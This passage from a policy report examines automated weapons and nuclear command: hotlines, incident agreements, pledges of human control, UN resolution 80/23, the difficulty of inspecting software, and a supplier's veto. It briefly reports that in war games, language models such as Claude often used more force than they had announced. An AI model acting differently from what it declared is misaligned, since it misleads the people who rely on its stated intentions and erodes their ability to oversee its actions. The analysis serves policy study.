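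Sceptics can also cite the Cold War, when rival powers backed opposite sides in many smaller wars without fighting a major war against each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this to careful management that sometimes barely worked. Rivals could talk to each other, had hours to decide, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and could keep some distance from what their allies did. Of these conditions, automated weapons would most directly threaten the time to decide.

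Horowitz thinks the states most tempted to take risks with automation are those that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. If he is right, the states most likely to end up in a flash war are also those for which pausing would be most dangerous.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A call between leaders can't stop the first minute of an automated exchange, because finding the leaders and explaining the problem would take longer than that, but the call could still prevent the second round.

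For a hotline to work, each side also has to believe what the other says. CNAS considers what would have happened if Soviet officers had telephoned Washington during the false alarm of 1983. American officials would have denied launching missiles whether or not they had launched any, so Moscow would have learned almost nothing from their answer. A hotline is more useful if the caller offers something the other side can check. For example, a government whose drone had malfunctioned could give the drone's position and invite the other side to shoot it down.

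Horowitz proposes an *autonomous incidents agreement*, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The naval agreement used notifications and shared information to reduce misunderstandings between ships, and Horowitz says it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under the new agreement, states would share information about autonomous systems in the field and notify each other about accidents.

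This would help with a problem peculiar to software. It is hard to prove that a drone fired because of a programming error, whereas a collision at sea leaves damage that both navies can examine. A state that had reported several harmless malfunctions in peacetime would be easier to believe when it reported a serious one. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, partly because outsiders can't see how autonomous a weapon is. States may also hesitate to reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

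Such modest agreements may be all that governments can reach for now. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology and the technology could change while they negotiate.

### Signals and distance

Two armies could agree in advance on a signal meaning "we have stopped". To work within seconds, the signal would have to be one that the other side's machines could recognise, such as a coded radio message. But an enemy could also send it just before an attack. In Payne's games, the models did what they had announced only about 70 per cent of the time, and Claude often used more force than it had announced once a game reached the nuclear level.

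The message should therefore suspend only automatic strikes, for a minute or two, and leave interceptors working. It would be more convincing if the sender also did something hard to fake, such as turning ships away or switching off the radars that guide missiles. These actions take longer, so they could confirm a halt but probably not start one.

Keeping the systems far apart requires less trust because each side can measure the distance with its own radar. At the speed of sound, a missile takes about a minute to travel 20 kilometres. If two systems that far apart replied only after a shot had landed, the toy model would have one reply in the first minute, and the strength would reach 1.2 instead of 237. If they replied as soon as they detected a launch, distance wouldn't slow the exchange. It would still give people time to divert or destroy missiles in flight, if the missiles could receive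 the order.

Separating forces has drawbacks. A navy that keeps its ships 100 kilometres from a disputed island may in effect give up the island, and neighbours with a long land border can't move their cities apart. Such neighbours could still keep automatic weapons back from the border and staff the forward positions with people. Faster missiles would require wider gaps, since a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about 12 seconds.

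## Whether a promise of human control can be checked and enforced

An army cannot see whether a person has to approve its enemy's next shot, though it can measure by radar how far away the enemy's weapons are. Governments have nevertheless promised to keep people in control, and some of their promises cover more of an automatic response than others.

### What states have promised

The best-known pledge is also one of the narrowest. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). France and Britain use broader wording, which covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. In October 2025, the United States joined them in repeating that broader wording in France's *Explanation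 of vote* (2025), so the American commitment has outlasted a change of president.

Suppose software combines radar and satellite data, reports to a president that an attack is 95 per cent certain and recommends a response, which the president approves. This satisfies the American and Chinese pledge, because a person made the decision. Under the wider formula, if producing the warning was a "critical" step, a person should have been involved in that too. Each government decides for itself which steps are critical.

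Neither text specifies when the person has to decide. A leader who chose a response in peacetime and left a computer to carry it out, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, could claim that a human had made the decision. North Korea could make the same claim about its law on automatic retaliation.

In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that "positive human actions" carry out the president's decision. This policy protects the steps after the decision better than the warning before it, and it sets no penalty for violations.

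The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, deals most directly with halting. Under it, states should be able to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system. It does not specify who should do this or how quickly. It may also not cover a flash war, because both sides' systems could be working as intended. An early version included the formula on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

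| Text | The launch decision | Warning and advice | Stopping a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| French, British and American formula | Covered | Covered where "critical" | Not covered |
| US defence act for 2025 | Covers carrying it out | Not directly covered | Not covered |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No nuclear provision | Only general safeguards | Covered |
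| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Only through general "control" |

### What the General Assembly demanded

Resolution 80/23 has the strongest provisions on nuclear weapons. It demands that states keep human control and oversight of their whole nuclear command, control and communications systems until they eliminate the weapons. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also urges them to tell other states how they put this into practice, though only voluntarily and without harming national security.

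The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that it is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Russia gave its reasons before the committee vote (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025) and India gave its reasons afterwards (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The Chinese and Pakistani reasons below come from RSIS.

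| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | It was premature, nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion, and nobody had agreed what AI or human control means |
| Israel | Against | Unclear; its statements at those two meetings dealt with other resolutions |
| North Korea | Against | Unclear |
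| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons |
| India | Abstained | The concepts needed more discussion, and AI might improve nuclear command |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks outside nuclear command and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and disclose information |

The Western complaint about balance doesn't fully explain a vote against, since Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about AI's benefits and both voted in favour. Russia's point about definitions is stronger. The Swiss delegate also said the text didn't account for what is specific to ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. But the same gap weakens the pledges that other nuclear powers have already made.

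The three Western states repeated their formula while voting no, and India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, so these votes do not show that the nuclear powers want machines to launch their weapons. RSIS thinks that the states that voted no wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico, which introduced the resolution, had given up much of its ambition in order to win these states over, and that they had still refused to support the resolution.

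Follow-up to resolution 80/23 has been modest. Mexico had assured delegates that the text created no new process and needed no money, and its only fixed next step was a place on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. The UN held a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, the first under its auspices, but under a separate resolution, 80/58, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed this one. Its delegation feared a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls resolution 80/23 a cautious move, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

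### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have come closer to binding rules on conventional weapons. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers and has been ratified by 128 countries. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair has since revised a draft called the *rolling text*. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from it, and by September 2026 more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026.

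The General Assembly has backed these talks by large majorities. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's members to finish the draft elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Support barely changed in 2026, when 163 states were in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

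The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the chance to turn that support into negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

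On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that diplomats are "very slow." Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

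The supporters could write a treaty outside the present convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, which are both leading developers of these weapons. The present convention has no inspectors, and it covers conventional weapons, so a treaty under it would not apply to nuclear warning systems.

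### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms-control inspectors have mostly counted large objects. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. These inspections worked because a state needs months or years to build a missile and can't easily hide a silo. They stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in 2026.

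A rule that a person must approve each launch may be a single setting in a program, which an engineer can change in minutes. Suppose that inspectors visit on 18 random days a year and that a state removes the approval step for three days during a crisis. The chance that at least one visit falls on those days is

*1 − (362/365)¹⁸ ≈ 14 per cent*

Even that is optimistic, because a state expecting war would probably turn inspectors away.

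Outside observers can sometimes tell that a battery fired without waiting for human approval, but they can't confirm from watching it that it did wait. A battery that returns fire within a tenth of a second can't have waited for anyone's approval, because nobody can press a key that fast. A ten-second delay could come from a careful officer or from a program built to wait.

To check a promise of human control, inspectors would have to read the software and see how it connects to the sensors and weapons. They would learn what kinds of false data might fool it, and they might also learn how long human approval takes. If an enemy knew that approval took twelve minutes, it would have a good reason to buy missiles that arrive in ten. States therefore have honest reasons to refuse an inspection, so a refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

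AI makes a promise of human control harder to check because there may be no single machine to inspect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that AI interacts across nuclear systems rather than operating as a separate piece of hardware. An inspector could find a person at the launch console and miss an AI model that sorts intelligence reports.

### What states could still check

The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that countries hold **fail-safe reviews**, which are independent checks of their own nuclear systems. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The organisation wants new reviews to question old assumptions, including that systems behave as designed and can be tested adequately by engineers. It also warns that advanced AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI,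 so a review team would need both kinds of expertise.

Such reviews are the most promising of these measures because they don't require trust between enemies. A government has its own reasons to prevent an accidental launch, and it can show its experts secrets that it would never show a foreign inspector. But a review does little to reassure a rival, who can't read the findings. A government could publish that a review took place, who led it and how many recommendations it accepted.

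**Published doctrine** is easy to produce, and officers and legislators can use it to hold a government to its promise. Other states can also notice when the wording changes, as they did when Russia widened its conditions for launch on warning in 2024. But a government can publish a procedure without following it. The text is more useful if it names the steps that require a person, because a promise of "human control" alone is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been broken.

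**Sealed logs** could help after an accident. At the end of each day, a computer would combine the record of warnings, approvals and orders with random data and turn the result into a short code called a *hash*. The state would give its rival only the code, which reveals nothing about the record. If a drone later fired by mistake, the state could hand over that day's record and the random data, and the rival could recompute the code. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the record since that day. It would not show that the record was true when the computer made it, or that the officer who pressed "approve" had looked at any evidence.

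**Exercises** let outsiders watch people at work. European states have invited foreign observers to large military exercises since the Cold War, and a nuclear power could similarly show how its officers handle a false alarm. Observers would learn that the officers can stop a response, but couldn't be sure that they would still be able to in a war, or that the software would be the same.

**Exchanging procedures** could reduce misunderstandings without revealing any code. Each side might describe who assesses a warning, which independent sensors must agree, and whom to call about a malfunction. This would support the incidents agreement that Horowitz proposes. States would probably leave out exact times and thresholds, the details an attacker would most like to know.

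De-alerting, which makes missiles physically slower to launch, offers better evidence. If a state stores warheads 50 kilometres from their missiles and needs six hours to fit them, no software change can launch them sooner. Inspectors could check the storage site, and satellites might see the lorries leave. But de-alerting could still lead states to race to rearm in a crisis, and it can't work for a ship's gun, which is useless unless it can fire at once. For weapons like that, other states have to rely largely on the owner's word.

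Enforcement is weaker still, because nuclear powers have no equivalent of a market regulator. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto them. A state that discovered a broken promise could protest, publish the evidence or drop its own restraint. Dropping restraint would punish the cheating state by making both states less safe.

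### Who may order a halt inside a state

A promise of human control also has to reach the people who could carry it out. Official texts are usually clearer about who may start a nuclear attack than about who may stop one. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review was an exception, promising a human in the loop for the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

The American president, as commander in chief, can order any American force to stop, but that authority is of little use once a missile is in flight, or if an exchange ends before anyone reaches the president.

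Commanders can halt the forces under them, within their orders. They can't overrule the president, but they must refuse a clearly unlawful order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that an officer could question an order and decline to proceed. He didn't know what would happen after that. The law generally presumes that an order is lawful, so an officer who refuses one risks a court martial. The duty to refuse unlawful orders is a weak safeguard against a mistaken launch, because an order based on a false alarm may look lawful.

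Operators are nearest to the controls, so they often have the most time to act, but they have the least authority. The Pentagon's weapons directive requires that they be able to switch a system off, but their commander decides when they may. On the Gettysburg's mission, a staff lawyer noticed a friendly track, while the captain and the admiral had the power to stop the second shot. A standing rule that anyone who sees a friendly track may call a temporary halt would have let the lawyer call one. It would also let one confused sailor interrupt a ship's defence, so it would suit a quiet patrol better than a missile attack.

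Congress can't act fast enough to halt an automated exchange, which might last one minute. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with a possible 30-day extension. Some members have proposed for years that a president should need a declaration of war before using nuclear weapons first, but Congress hasn't passed their bill. The bill wouldn't cover retaliation, so a president who believed a false warning could still launch.

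Legislators have more influence before an attack than during one. They can refuse to fund a system without a working halt, demand test results and write the approval step into law. A court might then enforce that law against a department that ignored it in peacetime, but would be very unlikely to do so during an attack.

In India, a political council under the prime minister must authorise nuclear use, and Pakistan gives the decision to a command authority of ministers and senior officers. A committee makes a rash launch less likely, but it could slow an order to stop if the members had to meet again. A sensible rule would require several people to approve an attack but let any one of them pause it. Strategists who want retaliation to be certain would object, because an enemy could then pause it by frightening or deceiving just one member.

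### Whether a supplier can keep a veto

Private companies now supply some of the software, and they may want to set their own limits on its use. In early 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that can keep a company out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

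The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That argument is strongest against a switch that a company could use to shut a system down in the middle of an operation. A supplier that disabled a missile-defence program during an attack might kill the people the program was protecting, and the supplier would probably know less about the situation than the crew.

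This argument is weaker against a condition agreed before the sale, which was closer to what Anthropic wanted. A manufacturer that thinks its product is too unreliable to choose targets alone has technical knowledge that the buyer may lack, and the buyer can go elsewhere. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 bars vendors from switching off military models without approval, but a company can still decline to sign a contract.

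A condition in a contract is also difficult to check. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company may be able to see the military's requests and block some of them. If it runs on a classified military network, the company may have to trust the military, much as one government has to trust another. The Pentagon can also buy from a competitor, so a limit that only one company insists on may change who supplies the weapon's software but not how the weapon works.
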